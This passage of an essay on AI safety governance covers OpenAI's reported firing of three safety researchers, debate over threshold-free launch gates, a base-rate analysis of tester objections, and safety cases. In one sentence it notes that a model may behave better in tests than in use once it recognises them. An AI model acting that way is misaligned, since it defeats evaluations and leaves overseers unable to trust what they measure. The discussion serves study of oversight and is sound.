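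A safety approval process that relies on people's judgment works only if they feel safe to object. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had broken its policies and "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

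The researchers gave their own account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

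On 9 October OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it had dismissed the researchers for a breach of trust, but did not say what information they had shared or which rule each had broken.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, especially about models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a person can break a sensible rule for a good cause. But the company has asked people to accept its findings without seeing them. The researchers have an interest in their version, but Korbak's description of what he was told is specific enough for OpenAI to contradict if it were false. Privacy or legal advice might stop the company from doing that.

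The dismissals' effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement over safety. Dent (2026) also highlighted this warning in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who can't tell which conversation with an assessor was improper may have fewer of them. That would weaken the embedded assessments, because outsiders often need someone inside to tell them which records to request. OpenAI had not given up on outside scrutiny, though, and announced its four assessors the following month, as the researchers had urged.

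HH's testers raised their objections inside the company, and no one has reported that OpenAI punished them. The October dismissals concern staff taking information outside the company, which is riskier for an employee and matters most after the internal process has failed.

### Are gates without numbers arbitrary?

An A/B test at least has a rule that people can write down beforehand. A safety standard that nobody outside the company can see may change from one launch to the next, depending on how tired the reviewers are or how badly the company needs the product. Developers can't plan for it, and a manager can use it to stop a rival team's project. With GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the public knows that one failed and the other passed, but not why.

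Using a number still requires judgment, because someone has to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. HH scored well on everything OpenAI measured. A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it recognises the test. If nobody has anticipated a problem, an experienced person's unease may be the only warning.

Companies could keep a record of such warnings to learn how much weight to give them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and that testers object to 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. They would object to 30 harmful updates and 95 harmless ones, so an objection would be right 24% of the time. Stopping every update they objected to would still be worthwhile if a harmful launch did more than about three times as much damage as a needless delay (95/30 ≈ 3.2). A harmful launch could easily do far more damage than that if hundreds of millions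 of people use the model.

A company that stops every doubtful launch never learns which ones would have done harm. It could instead give those models to a small group of volunteers, or build a test for the specific fault the testers described, and then compare the results with the testers' objections. A two-week delay to do this is much easier to defend than a permanent veto based on a feeling.

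Regulators of aviation and nuclear power rely on an alternative to thresholds and hunches called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

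OpenAI's guidelines concern training and misaligned behaviour, but a company could require the same kind of document before it changes a chatbot's personality. The team would have to state who the change might harm, what evidence it had that the change would not harm them, and how it had answered each tester who objected. For HH, someone would have had to write and sign an explanation of why a rise in users returning daily outweighed the objection of the team that said the model felt off.
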